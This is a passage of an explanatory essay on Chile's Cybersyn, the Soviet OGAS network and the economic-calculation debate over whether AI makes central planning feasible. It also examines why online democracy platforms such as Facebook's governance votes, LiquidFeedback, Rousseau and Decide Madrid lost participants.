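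The network became more useful afterwards. CORFO staff began writing a daily report, with charts, on production, transport and bottlenecks, and delivered it to the palace by hand. Its figures were a few days old instead of six months old. The network helped the government again during the truckers' second strike in August 1973, and the reports continued until that September.

Flores and Beer drew opposite conclusions from the strike. Flores had become minister of economics because of it, and in that job he saw how little the system could do about inflation, foreign credit or the danger of a coup. He told Medina that a control room "is not going to stop tanks and planes and bigger strikes". Beer thought the strike had proved the value of cybernetics, and he wanted to apply it to distribution, consumption and eventually all of government.

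One of Beer's wider schemes, Project Cyberfolk, would have put dials in a sample of homes so people could show how pleased or displeased they were while a politician spoke on television. Beer hoped that a government that could see discontent would respond to it instead of repressing it. A few prototypes existed. The dial has a more severe form of the weakness in Perot's electronic town meetings, because viewers could react to what they heard but could not say why or raise their own subjects.

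### Who built the factory models

Beer said repeatedly that workers should control Cybersyn. He thought there was "no-one better qualified to model a plant" than someone who had spent their working life there, and that workers who had built a model would understand what the computer did with it. He planned to offer training courses to workers' committees and to set up simple operations rooms in the factories, with blackboards instead of screens.

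But engineers built the models. They were told to work with the workers' committees, but according to Tomás Kohn, who modelled several textile mills, they often talked down to the workers or ignored them and dealt with management. Engineers had been visiting factories since early 1972, but Beer pressed hardest for workers to do the modelling only in the months after the October strike. The coup cut short the training courses before they had any visible effect.

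Beer chose large buttons instead of a keyboard for the operations room so that people who could not type, including workers, could use the room. He said this would also do away with the "girl" who would otherwise sit between the men and the machine. Medina takes the remark as a sign that when the designers spoke of workers, they meant men in factories and did not count typists.

However, Raimundo Beca, the interventor at the electrical equipment maker Mademsa, recalled that workers there used the charts of key indicators for their own purposes, to argue for bonuses. Beca was also the director of ECOM and hardly neutral about the system. When he left the factory, all work on Cybersyn there stopped, so the workers had the benefit of it only as long as a manager wanted them to.

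Beer's team did not fully share his aims. In May 1973 Espejo wrote to him that ideological problems were secondary for the government in the short run, and that the way to dismantle the bureaucracy was to use models to find effective economic solutions. This was a reasonable position in a country where prices had risen by 183 percent in a year, but Beer found it technocratic. A month earlier, Kohn had written to him that he had not met one manager who cared about the central idea. Managers accepted the work as long as it made traditional management more efficient, and Kohn feared that it might create more bureaucracy. Beer also warned that the tools could become instruments of oppression if a government adopted them without the reorganisation. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build similar systems.

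### Three verdicts

The coup ended Project Cybersyn, and some admirers believe it cut off a promising system before anyone could find out what it would do. The military questioned members of the team but then lost interest, because the new government meant to sell off state companies and had no use for a system to manage them. Medina thinks nobody can say how the complete system would have affected Chile's revolution, and 22 months was a short time to build a national system. More time might well have produced faster processing and more trained programmers.

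But Cybersyn already had problems before the coup. Managers were sending their figures late, CORFO was seeing results that should have gone to the factories first, and Flores had turned to other work. More time would not have changed what the system measured, which was materials, energy and attendance. Chile's economy was suffering from inflation, hoarding, a black market, a lack of foreign credit and worsening political conflict, and five indicators per plant could show only the effects of these problems. The system might show that a mill was short of cotton, but not that the country had no dollars to buy it.

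Shalizi, whose review relies on Medina's book, considers the telex network useful and the rest of Cybersyn of little practical value. On this view, a finished Cybersyn would have been an early dashboard that displayed performance figures and raised an alarm when one of them changed. It would not have been a planning system, because people would still have had to find another supplier or repair the machine themselves. It also depended on managers reporting honestly, and those who expected consequences would have had reasons to adjust their figures, as Soviet planners knew well. Shalizi adds that the software would now run on anyone's phone, which weakens the case for sending the data to the centre. A factory could detect its own anomalies, and the centre would need the figures only if it could combine them usefully, for example to trace how a shortage at one plant will affect the next.

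This is the most convincing of the verdicts, with the reservation that the daily report did improve how the government saw its economy. It gave ministers figures from the previous week instead of from six months earlier, and it continued to do so long after the October emergency had passed, though this improvement owed more to the telex machines than to the computer.

Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* calls the project "a masterful branding effort". In its account, a small, ambitious faction used the 1971 strike at the Yarur mill, where workers demanded nationalisation, to insert an esoteric scheme into the government's economic plans and strengthen its own position. Parts of the record support this. Flores belonged to a small party in the coalition, and a colleague reported at the time that, after the October strike, Flores thought he could win support through "a certain myth" about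 his scientific qualifications. Beer asked the folk singer Ángel Parra to write a song about the project. He also drafted a speech for Allende to open the operations room, but Allende never gave it.

However, Cybersyn did not work very well as branding in Allende's Chile. The press coverage that Medina describes began in January 1973, more than a year into the work, and much of it was hostile. A British newspaper ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer", and the Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* said that the government "controls us by computer". Both greatly exaggerated the system's power. Its glamour came later, and Shalizi suspects that the photographs of the operations room and Allende's fate have much to do with it. The verdict that Cybersyn was branding fits the operations room fairly well, but it hardly fits the telex network, because branding would not have needed 2,000 messages a day.

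### Medina's lessons for algorithmic regulation

In the 2015 paper, Medina treats Cybersyn as an early case of what the publisher Tim O'Reilly calls algorithmic regulation. A government decides what result it wants, measures in real time whether it is getting it, uses algorithms to adjust what it does, and periodically checks that the algorithms are working. Chile's government wanted higher production and used the daily indicators to measure progress. Cyberstride flagged problems, but people had to make the adjustments. The coup came before anyone could do much to check how well the system worked.

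Medina draws five lessons from the case. A state can push designers towards goals that a market would not reward, such as a larger role for workers. Old equipment can do new jobs. Collecting less data protects people's freedom. Citizens should be able to see how an algorithm works and have democratic control over it. And reformers should think about the whole organisation instead of adding a device and leaving the rest unchanged.

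The telex machines are good evidence for the lesson about old equipment. What happened to the alerts supports the lesson about organisations, since CORFO kept working from the top down, only with better information. The evidence for the other lessons is weaker. The Chilean state did inspire Beer to design for workers, but it did not get the engineers to carry out the design, and Medina acknowledges that the workers' insight into the software was only theoretical. Sending only a handful of figures a day did keep most of what happened in a factory private from the government, but mainly because operators could not type more and the computer could not process more. A government with modern sensors would have to choose to collect so little.

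Medina also describes the interventor's grace period as a protection built into the design, but it was a promise about how officials would behave. Medina closes by proposing that algorithms become more like law, with proper procedures for adopting them and organisations to oversee their use. That proposal would apply to this kind of promise, because an interventor who found out that CORFO had seen the mill's figures first would have needed somewhere to complain.

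## Would better computers have made national planning work?

OGAS, the All-State Automated System, was a plan to run the Soviet economy through a national computer network. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted it from 1962 until his death in 1982, but the Soviet Union never built it. Economists had been arguing since 1920 about whether any central office could plan an economy well. Glushkov argued that one could with enough computers. Computers are now fast enough for the arithmetic, but a planner also needs knowledge, honest reports and an agreed goal.

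### Glushkov's network

Soviet planners set output targets that passed down through ministries and regional offices to each factory, and a mistake in one target caused shortages further along. Reynolds (2017), in *The Soviet web*, puts the number of officials tracking all this at 3 million in 1960, and reports a forecast that the job would take the entire working population within twenty years. Factories coped with shortages by using *tolkachi* ("pushers"), who found supplies outside the plan. Mamali (2017), reviewing Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes them as hidden networks that solved problems without challenging the system.

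Cybernetics looked like a better remedy, though Soviet officials had until recently condemned it as a reactionary American pseudoscience. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, discovered the field's founding book in a secret library in 1952. In 1959 he wrote to the leadership proposing that computers, including military ones, help run the civilian economy. He lost his party membership and his army post over a second letter.

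Glushkov's design had three levels: a main centre in Moscow, a few hundred regional centres, and about 20,000 computers at factories and other production sites. Managers and authorised workers would enter and consult information in a shared database. Electronic receipts would replace cash, and the state would keep a file on every worker. The government would still decide by plan instead of by market price, but computer models would predict imbalances. Reynolds gives the cost as 20 billion rubles over thirty years, with 300,000 operators. Other estimates reach 100 billion. Cybersyn was much smaller, with a few daily figures per plant and a shared mainframe.

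### The meeting of 1 October 1970

Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. He was counting on Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the premier, but both were absent. In Reynolds's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, used their absence to push through a counterproposal to allow computers at important production sites but not link them. Mamali adds that Glushkov had to listen to a speech about a poultry farm that had raised egg production with a machine that turned on music when a hen laid an egg. The story fits the counterproposal, since such a machine helps one farm without sending data anywhere else.

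Peters describes the project as "neither fully rejected nor approved", according to Yee (2017), *How Not to Network a Nation*, another review of the book. Glushkov lost the funding for the network, but OGAS remained an official programme. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) calls it the most important large-scale effort of the 1970s to improve Soviet economic management, and a technological successor to the failed economic reforms of 1965.

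The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor, says that the 1971 party congress approved the idea of linking all major units of the economy. Other accounts say it endorsed only more local systems. Either way, the state kept buying computers. The contractor cites an estimate of 24.5 billion rubles for all spending on computing in the economy from 1966 to 1985, more than Reynolds's figure for the whole of OGAS.

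### Rivalry, or too big a plan

Benjamin Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames infighting rather than backward technology, since the Soviet military had working networks. The economy was a hierarchy on paper, but in practice ministries competed with little to restrain them. Their power came from managing their parts of the economy, so they stood to lose from a system that would automate much of that work. Yet reformers needed the support of the ministries they meant to reform. The American government, by contrast, paid researchers to cooperate on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists", Peters writes in the book's introduction, part of which appears in e-flux conversations' *How Not to Network a Nation*.

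Yee thinks the plan itself was the problem. OGAS was huge and depended on reforming or even rebuilding the whole Soviet economy. ARPANET, by contrast, began as a plaything for graduate students, with no specific goals, in a country that had spare computers and telephone lines. Reynolds also finds OGAS "absurdly ambitious" in retrospect and doubts that early mainframes could have processed so much data.

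The later record supports Yee on whether the network would have worked. According to the CIA report, the hardware for a national network did not exist when planners first studied the idea in 1964–66, and twenty years later industry was still supplying factories with slow, unreliable machines. The military networks are weaker evidence than Peters suggests, since the armed forces presumably got equipment first and had far fewer sites to connect. But rivalry better explains why ministers who were willing to pay for computers did not want them linked. Poor hardware and rivalry also reinforced each other, because a network for a single industry would have made fewer enemies.

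Neither explanation takes the factory managers into account. At the end of 1985, official statistics listed 3,672 computerised management systems in a country with about 44,000 industrial enterprises, and most of these systems did little more than accounting. According to the CIA report, one reason was that computers threatened managers' ability to control and manipulate information. Its figures fit this explanation, since between 1981 and 1985 the country added about 180 management systems a year but 520 systems for controlling physical processes. A computer can regulate a furnace without revealing to the ministry how much more the factory could produce. But process control is also a better-defined job for a computer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

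### From Mises to Hayek

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarises the economists' argument, which began with Ludwig von Mises. Suppose a planner can build a power line with 10 tonnes of aluminium or 20 tonnes of copper. The better choice depends on what else the country could do with each metal, and the weights alone don't show that. In a market, other users bid for both metals, so the metals' prices give the planner at least a rough answer. Mises argued that when the state owns all the mines and factories, nobody really buys or sells such goods, so they have no meaningful prices and planners cannot rationally compare one way of producing something with another.

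Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board announces a price for copper, and factories order what they want at that price. The board raises the price if they order more than there is and lowers it if copper piles up. The American technocrats' energy certificates would have fixed the price of boots however many people wanted them, but Lange's board would have raised it when boots ran short. Lange accepted that planners need prices that reflect scarcity, but denied that only private owners trading with one another could produce them.

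The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found another way to get such prices. He treated planning as a problem of getting the most output from limited resources. The solution gives each scarce resource an accounting price. If one more tonne of copper would let the plan deliver two more motors, a tonne of copper is worth two motors. A planner who knew every resource and every production method could therefore calculate prices without a market.

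Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that no planner could know all this. The facts are scattered among millions of people, they change while the planner is working, and some are tacit, meaning people use them without being able to state them. A foreman may know that one machine jams in damp weather and that a rival supplier's parts will do in an emergency. In a market he does not have to report this. He acts on it when he places an order, and the order slightly affects the price.

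Hayek's argument does not show that markets always do this well. Prices can leave out the harm done by pollution, and they give more weight to people with more money. Fernández Salguero cites the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, who read Hayek as describing the market as an algorithm, whose merits depend on competition, institutions and the kind of knowledge involved.

### The arithmetic of a plan

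Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that modern computers could plan production in detail and in physical units. Their method draws on input-output tables, which list how much of each good goes into making every other. The economist Wassily Leontief introduced these tables in the 1930s.

Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for mining equipment. Consumers want 95 tonnes of steel and no coal. If *s* is the steel to produce and *c* the coal, then:

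*s* = 0.1*c* + 95

*c* = 0.5*s*

The answer is 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, because the mines use five tonnes of steel. A computer can also reach this answer in rounds. It starts with 95 tonnes of steel, then calculates that mining the coal to make them takes another 4.75 tonnes of steel, and that mining the coal for those 4.75 tonnes takes another 0.24. After three rounds, the total is already 99.99 tonnes.

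The same method works for thousands of goods, because most goods are used directly to make only a few others, so most entries in the table are zero. Fernández Salguero reports running ninety such rounds for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. Cockshott and Cottrell are right on this point, and the size of the calculation is no longer a good argument against planning.

A usable plan must also account for late deliveries and for factories substituting one material for another, and planners have to redo the figures whenever something breaks. Faster computers and AI can make all of this easier, because it is still calculation from known facts.

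### Collecting the knowledge

Sensors and electronic payments now record much of what Soviet clerks copied out by hand. AI could also record knowledge that does not fit in a table. Planners could use a language model to read a foreman's maintenance notes or interview him about a machine that jams. They could then learn what he knows with less effort, and he would not have to fit it into a ministry's categories.

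Some knowledge would still be unavailable to planners. The foreman may be unable to describe how he hears that a bearing is wearing out, though a microphone and a well-trained model might also detect it. Other facts do not exist yet, such as whether people will like a product that nobody has made. AI can make a better guess, but somebody has to build the product and offer it to people to find out. Planners could run such trials if they were willing to pay for many that failed.

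### Two factories that report 80

Better data collection is of limited use when people have a reason to mislead the planner. Suppose two factories can each make 100 units a month. Their directors earn a bonus for meeting a target, and the planner sets a higher target for a factory that reports a higher capacity. A director who reports 100 will lose the bonus the first time a machine breaks down, so both report 80. Even a perfect optimiser would then plan for 160 units instead of the possible 200, and a fifth of the potential output would be lost.

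The records soon appear to confirm the reports. Neither director will produce 100, because that would reveal the spare capacity, so each factory makes 80 and meets its target. A forecasting model trained on these records will also put capacity at 80, and each further year of data will strengthen that estimate. The directors also want spare capacity so that they have something to trade when their own supplies fail to arrive.

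AI could help an inspector find capacity that factories hide. Electricity meters might show that a factory's machines stand idle for a fifth of the month, and a model could compare each factory with others like it. But the comparison would not reveal the hidden capacity if every factory held back the same share. Directors who knew about the meters could also run the machines slowly or schedule unnecessary repairs, and use AI to write a convincing explanation.

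A different bonus might do more than a better computer. Suppose a director earns 2 points for every unit promised and 1 for every unit above the promise, and loses 3 for every unit short of it. The factory can still make 100:

| Units promised | Units made | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 160 + 20 = 180 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 120 | 100 | 240 − 60 = 180 |

The director now does best by promising honestly. But if the ministry uses this year's 100 to set harder terms next year, the director again has a reason to say 80. The scheme works only if directors trust the ministry to leave the terms alone, and no computer can guarantee that it will.

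Targets can also change what a factory makes, much as the French tax on windows changed houses. If a ministry measures sheet steel in tonnes, a factory can meet its target most easily by rolling thick sheets, even if its customers need thin ones. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in its result, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A planner can catch more of these tricks by adding measures, but managers can then look for ways around the new targets.

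### Agreeing on the goal

Suppose both directors tell the truth and the planner has 200 units of steel to allocate between hospitals and tractors. The optimiser needs a number for how many tractors one hospital is worth. A different number will produce a different, equally optimal plan. In OGAS, the Politburo would have supplied the number. In a market, it depends partly on who has money to spend.

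AI can show what each choice would lead to, and it may reveal that some disagreements rest on mistaken facts. But it cannot work out from the data the correct number of tractors to give up for a hospital, because people who agree on all the facts may still want different things. Faster computers therefore help least with this obstacle, and using them may hide it by making somebody's priorities look like a technical result.

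### A simulation that the planner always wins

Fernández Salguero uses a computer model to compare planning with markets. The program generates artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, and tries three systems in each. In the first, a planner observes demand with an error of about 3 percent, calculates what every sector must produce, and puts essential goods first. In the second, an ordinary market, firms respond to expected profits while prices adjust over ten rounds. The third, a "meta-market", has smoother prices and a larger built-in reserve against shortages.

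A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and environmental damage, so lower scores are better. It adds up the scores under 25 sets of weights, to allow for disagreement about which losses matter most.

| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, first ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
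| Average loss, five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner did better than the meta-market in every economy and under every set of weights. The program also searched for conditions that would make the planner do worse than the meta-market, such as cyberattacks, corruption and broken transport, and found none. The gap was smallest when productive capacity was short. In that case, under the least favourable weights, the planner's loss reached 96 percent of the meta-market's.

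Fernández Salguero says this does not show planning to be better, and the details of the model support that. The program assigns firms to sectors at random. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, about 59 sectors should have no firm, since 150 × (149/150)^140 ≈ 59. In the economy that Fernández Salguero checked, 61 had none, and no firm could move into an empty sector however profitable it was. The planner, by contrast, supplies every sector from the start. It also has a rule that raises essential supplies towards 94 percent of demand where capacity allows, while the markets have no emergency rationing or public purchasing. That rule accounts for much of the planner's success in the fuel crisis.

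The scoring also has faults. In the coal and steel example, it would count all 100 tonnes of steel as available to consumers, including the five the mines use up. It also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so the search for weaknesses could not have found any violations.

The test of honest reporting doesn't match the two-factory example any better. In it, 1,500 participants exaggerate their needs and are fined if their claims differ too much from an audit figure, which catches 91 percent of them. But the audit figure is always fairly close to the truth, and nobody can tamper with it. A planner with such an auditor could have asked the auditor what each factory can make.

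According to its title, the paper also tests polycentric planning, in which several partly independent centres share authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that such arrangements can govern complex systems. But the program's planner is entirely centralised, since the regions have no budgets and make no decisions. The simulation therefore does not test the kind of planning that might best answer Hayek, in which local planners act on what they know and a centre coordinates flows between them.

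### Does AI reopen the question?

Hopes for an automated economy continued after OGAS. Reynolds points to *Inventing the Future*, by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, which imagines an economy run by millions of connected devices. Fernández Salguero argues more modestly that computing widens the range of institutions that could work, but does not show which is best. On this view, large companies already plan across long supply chains, and real economies mix planning with markets.

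AI strengthens this case, because it can help with knowledge as well as arithmetic. It could make planning work much better where people broadly agree on the goal and inspectors can measure the results, such as in running an electricity grid or distributing vaccines. But firms in a market can use the same tools, so better AI does not by itself favour a national planner.

The comparison with large companies is also limited, because a company that plans its own production still buys copper at a price that reflects what other buyers would pay, and it loses money if its managers hide too much spare capacity for too long. A national planner would have to replace both checks. AI might estimate the price of copper quite well, but the estimate would depend on reports from mines and factories whose directors know how the planner will use those reports.

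## Why do online democracy platforms lose their users?

Soviet planners had to infer what people needed from reports that factory directors had reason to falsify. Online democracy platforms can instead ask people directly, at almost no cost. Facebook, a German party, an Italian party, the city of Madrid and a group of Taiwanese volunteers all tried this between 2009 and 2015. Most eligible people never took part or soon stopped, most likely because taking part required effort and rarely changed anything.

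### What half an hour is worth

A city resident is thinking of spending half an hour on a proposal for her street. She would read it, look through the comments and vote. The proposal would be worth 100 euros to her. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her vote decides the result, and a 10 percent chance that the city then acts on it. Her expected return is:

0.001 × 0.1 × €100 = €0.01

That is one cent for half an hour's effort. Because the numbers are multiplied together, improving one of them does little if the others stay small. Her return would rise only to ten cents if the city promised to carry out every result, and it would fall to zero if the city ignored them all. Software designers mostly try to shorten the half hour, but even five minutes is a lot to give for one cent.

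The sum counts only personal gain, so it explains why people stay away better than why anyone comes.

### Facebook's 30 percent rule

In 2009, after users protested against new terms of use, Facebook let them vote on the documents that govern the site. A result would bind the company only if 30 percent of active users voted. Facebook held three votes:

| Vote | Users | Voters | Turnout | Voters' choice | Facebook's decision |
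|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | over 600,000 | 0.32% | about 75% for the new documents | adopted the new |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the existing ones | adopted the new |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for the existing ones | adopted the new |

The turnout and result of the first vote come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that a binding result would have needed about 60 million voters. Facebook waived the threshold for that vote, and ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports that Facebook would consider lowering it for future votes. In 2012 the threshold was still 30 percent, or some 300 million people.

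In June 2012 Facebook treated the result of a user vote as advisory and went ahead with its changes, according to a statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. The changes in December included ending the votes. Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had tried hard to get people to vote, with emails and notices in their news feeds. The 589,141 votes against the changes had less effect than a few written comments, which Schrage said had led to clarifications, for example about sharing information with affiliated companies.

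Facebook followed only the result that supported its own position. Researchers quoted by ITPro had called the first vote "democracy theatre". Facebook decided what to do with the results, as AI companies do in the public consultations they now hold. The turnout threshold also made abstaining a good tactic for users who supported Facebook's changes in 2012, because voting would add to the turnout and could only help the other side.

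About as many people voted in December 2012 as in April 2009, but the site had grown fivefold, so the lower turnout percentage doesn't necessarily mean that users lost interest.

### How LiquidFeedback produced super-voters

The German Pirate Party adopted the voting software LiquidFeedback in May 2010. Any member could make a proposal, and others could enter rival ones. If one member proposed subsidies for wind turbines, for example, another could propose subsidizing solar fields instead. A proposal with enough initial supporters went to a vote, where it typically needed a two-thirds majority to pass. The party used the results to find out what its members thought and to prepare proposals for its congresses.

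Members who lacked the time to vote could delegate their vote to someone else for one issue, a subject area or everything, and could take it back at any time. Delegation was transitive, meaning delegates could pass on the votes they had received along with their own. If nine people delegate to Ben, he casts ten votes. If Ben and nine others with ten votes each delegate to Clara, she casts 101 votes, although only ten people chose her directly and the other ninety may never have heard of her. Users with many delegated votes became known as super-voters.

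*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. These contained 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, or about 77 per proposal, on a platform with 13,836 registered users. Most users received no delegations, and only 38 had more than a hundred. Delegated votes became more concentrated over time. Early on, small groups often delegated to one another in different subject areas, but later most delegations went to super-voters who did not delegate back.

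When people chose delegates, activity seems to have mattered more than shared views. The median user who received delegations had voted 64 times, compared with 8 times for users overall. Before a delegation, the user and their delegate had voted the same way 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two users picked at random.

The study distinguishes between having the power to change a result and using it. A super-voter had that power when the other votes were close enough for her block to decide the result, and she used it when the result would have been different without her. On average, super-voters reversed the result in only about one in three of the votes they could have decided. They also sided with the majority of direct voters more often than ordinary users did. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the count, 84.9 percent of the results stayed the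 same.

The study concludes that super-voters used their power wisely and kept the system stable. But if delegations changed 15 percent of results across all the proposals, they changed nearly a thousand results. The comparison also assumes that the people who delegated would not have voted otherwise.

As users gained experience, they became more critical, and the share of proposals they approved when voting for themselves fell from about 80 percent to below 50 percent. Delegated votes kept overall approval stable at about 70 percent, just above the usual two-thirds requirement. Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters felt pressure not to block proposals because everyone could see their votes. If so, proposals kept passing partly because delegates were reluctant to reject them, though nobody knows how the absent members would have voted.

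*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), which looks for ways to spread delegated votes more evenly, points out that a balance of power is just as desirable when super-voters behave responsibly. Kling and colleagues also warn that there is no reason to assume this behaviour will last.

Their data provide a rough check on the 1 in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. Only one proposal on record ended in an exact tie, but more results fell near two-thirds than near half, so one vote probably mattered more often than the single tie suggests. For a platform of this size, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess.

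Use of LiquidFeedback rose and fell with the party's fortunes. The number of active users grew strongly after the Berlin branch won 8.9 percent of the vote in 2011, then fell sharply 180 days after the party's programme congress that year. Kling and colleagues counted users as inactive after 180 days without a login, so many of these people had last logged in around the time of the congress. They had probably come to prepare proposals for it and left once that was done. Many more users became inactive after a subsequent debate about super-voters, in which members questioned whether the system was democratic. The timing suggests that the debate drove some of them away, but the database does not record why users left.

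### Who set the questions on Rousseau

The comedian Beppe Grillo and the web strategist Gianroberto Casaleggio founded Italy's Five Star Movement in 2009. They saw party officials as unnecessary go-betweens and wanted members to decide through online votes that bound the whole party. Members first voted on Grillo's blog, then moved in 2016 to a platform called Rousseau.

The leaders decided what members voted on, how to word the question and when to hold the vote, as Deseriis and Vittori (2019) show in *The Impact of Online Participation Platforms on the Internal Democracy*. Under the party's 2017 statute, only the political head or the guarantor, a lifetime post reserved for Grillo, could call an online vote. A third of the members could call an assembly, but at the end of 2017 that meant about 45,000 people, more than had taken part in nearly any of the party's votes. Members also had no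 good way to find one another, because Rousseau had no forum, chat or mailing list for them and only the leadership could contact everyone.

Members of the Five Star Movement could upload ideas for laws and vote on them, but not debate or amend them together. The party's members of parliament then screened the winning ideas, and very few became bills. Members could more easily influence bills that politicians had drafted. Between 2013 and 2021, elected representatives had to post their drafts on the platform before introducing them in parliament, as Tronconi and Bailo (2024) describe in *Law-making and online participatory democracy in the Five Star Movement*. Members could send comments to the representative, but not to each other.

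Turnout fell from 64 percent in the first online vote, the primaries of December 2012, to an average of 14.7 percent in 2017. But membership grew from 31,000 to 135,000 over the same period, so both turnout figures work out to about 19,800 voters. The party had gained some 100,000 members without increasing its typical number of voters, much as Facebook had grown without gaining voters.

This looks more like a steady core of voters within a growing membership than like people giving up. Joining was free and took a few minutes, and people who lost interest rarely cancelled their membership. The individuals in the core may have changed, since the totals do not show who voted. Either way, the party could not claim that the votes represented its members as well as they had in 2012. *From online participation to offline consensus?* (Vittori and de Candia, 2018) reports that online participation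 fell while the party was rising to first place in the polls. Even the vote to choose the party's candidate for prime minister in September 2017 drew only 37,442 of about 150,000 eligible members.

The leaders also held many votes, 31 in 2017 alone. These included 20 on parts of the party programme, which drew an average turnout of 13 percent. Deseriis and Vittori compare this with Switzerland and California, where frequent referendums coincide with low turnout. But more than 87,000 people voted on a new party statute in 2016, when the ballot stayed open for a month, and 51,000 helped choose presidential nominees in 2015. The same members were using much the same system, so boredom with online voting cannot fully explain the low turnout. More of them voted when the stakes were high than when the result was predictable. For example, Luigi Di Maio had no serious challenger in the September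 2017 vote and won with 82 percent.

Members overruled the leadership twice in 2014, on decriminalising illegal immigration and on whether Grillo should meet Matteo Renzi, the leader of the Democratic Party. In the following years, up to late 2018, they backed the leaders every time. In 2018, 94 percent approved a coalition with the radical-right League. Piva, in *Forze politiche e garanzie giuridiche*, notes that members later also approved one with the Democratic Party, and suspects that the leaders' wish to enter and stay in government had prevailed.

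Members of the same party tend to agree, and they may have trusted their leaders to judge which deal was possible. The votes to expel dissenting members of parliament are stronger evidence of control, because the website prominently displayed the case for expulsion and left out the dissenters' side.

Members also had to trust the operator, an association headed by Davide Casaleggio, the co-founder's son. In 2019 Italy's privacy authority fined it 50,000 euros for weaknesses that left Rousseau open to hackers, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2019). Blitz Quotidiano's *M5S, 50mila euro di multa a Rousseau* reports the authority's finding that votes could be manipulated. Staff shared login details, so nobody could tell who had done what. The association accused the authority's president, a former Democratic Party politician, of bias.

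The party and the association split over money, though Piva thinks the deeper cause was a disagreement about what the party should become. Each of the party's members of parliament was supposed to pay the association 300 euros a month, but many had stopped. In April 2021 the association demanded about 450,000 euros. The party's acting leader, Vito Crimi, rejected the claim and asked for the party members' data. The association refused to hand it over until the party paid, and questioned whether Crimi had the authority to ask.

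For several weeks, a party that meant to govern itself through online votes could not get its own list of voters. On 1 June, the privacy authority ruled that the party controlled the data and the association only processed it on the party's behalf, and gave the association five days to hand over the data. The association complied but kept the platform, which it planned to open to other civic groups.

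The party moved to another service, SkyVote. That August, 67,064 of 115,130 eligible members, or 58 percent, voted on making the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte party president. Turnout was far above the 2017 average, but this is weak evidence that the new software raised participation, since the party's future was at stake and members had also turned out for important votes on Rousseau. Members also had no more choice than before. Conte was the only candidate, and 93 percent voted yes. According to *To Be or Not to Be ‘Rousseauian’*, the party had been giving up its digital ideals since its success in the 2018 election, and its 2021 statute made it more like a traditional party.

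### One proposal in 28,000

Madrid's city government opened Decide Madrid in 2015 under a new mayor, Manuela Carmena. Any resident could propose a measure, and proposals supported by 1 percent of registered voters, about 26,000 people, went to a public vote. The GovLab's *Beyond Protest* explains that the Spanish constitution does not permit binding referendums, although People Powered's *Spotlight* calls this vote binding. The council promised only to study a winning proposal for 30 days and then decide.

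Nearly 400,000 people registered on Decide Madrid in its first three years. Residents submitted 28,000 proposals, but the city had implemented only one by the time The GovLab published *Learning from Decide Madrid* (2022), an analysis the council commissioned. The number of proposals had fallen every year. The GovLab thinks the lack of results may have discouraged people. That is plausible, but the number may also have fallen because a new website tends to attract a burst of ideas that people have had for years.

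Council refusals were only part of the problem. Some proposals were for things the city had no power to do, such as building an airport in a neighbouring town, and city staff were not allowed to give feedback that might have improved them. Many others were duplicates, including numerous demands to fine people who did not clean up after their dogs. If 30,000 residents want such fines but split their support equally among five versions, each version gets 6,000 supporters and none reaches the threshold. The platform had no feature to help people with similar proposals find each other and work together.

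Finland's national platform shows that a similar threshold can work. Parliament there must consider any petition with 50,000 signatures, which is also about 1 percent of the population. By 2022, 56 of more than 1,000 petitions had reached that number, and one of them led Parliament to legalize same-sex marriage. People may collect signatures partly because they know Parliament must consider a petition that gets enough of them.

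Decide Madrid also ran a participatory budget, in which residents proposed and chose projects for the city to pay for. The city set aside 50 to 100 million euros a year for it, and it drew more people than any other part of the site. The money was probably the reason, since the residents and the website were the same. But after a change of government, the city discarded 182 projects approved under the previous government and halved the budget, according to Democracy Technologies. The number of proposals on the platform also fell considerably.

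Consul Democracy, the organisation behind Madrid's platform, presents it as having survived a change of government and says about 200 governments now use the same software. The website did survive, but that may be little comfort to residents whose projects won the vote and were then dropped.

### vTaiwan after Uber

vTaiwan began at an event for volunteer programmers in December 2014, where a government minister asked them to build a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy, according to Participedia. Its best-known case came the next year, when taxi drivers were protesting against the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants wrote short comments and voted on each other's through Polis, software that groups together people who vote alike.

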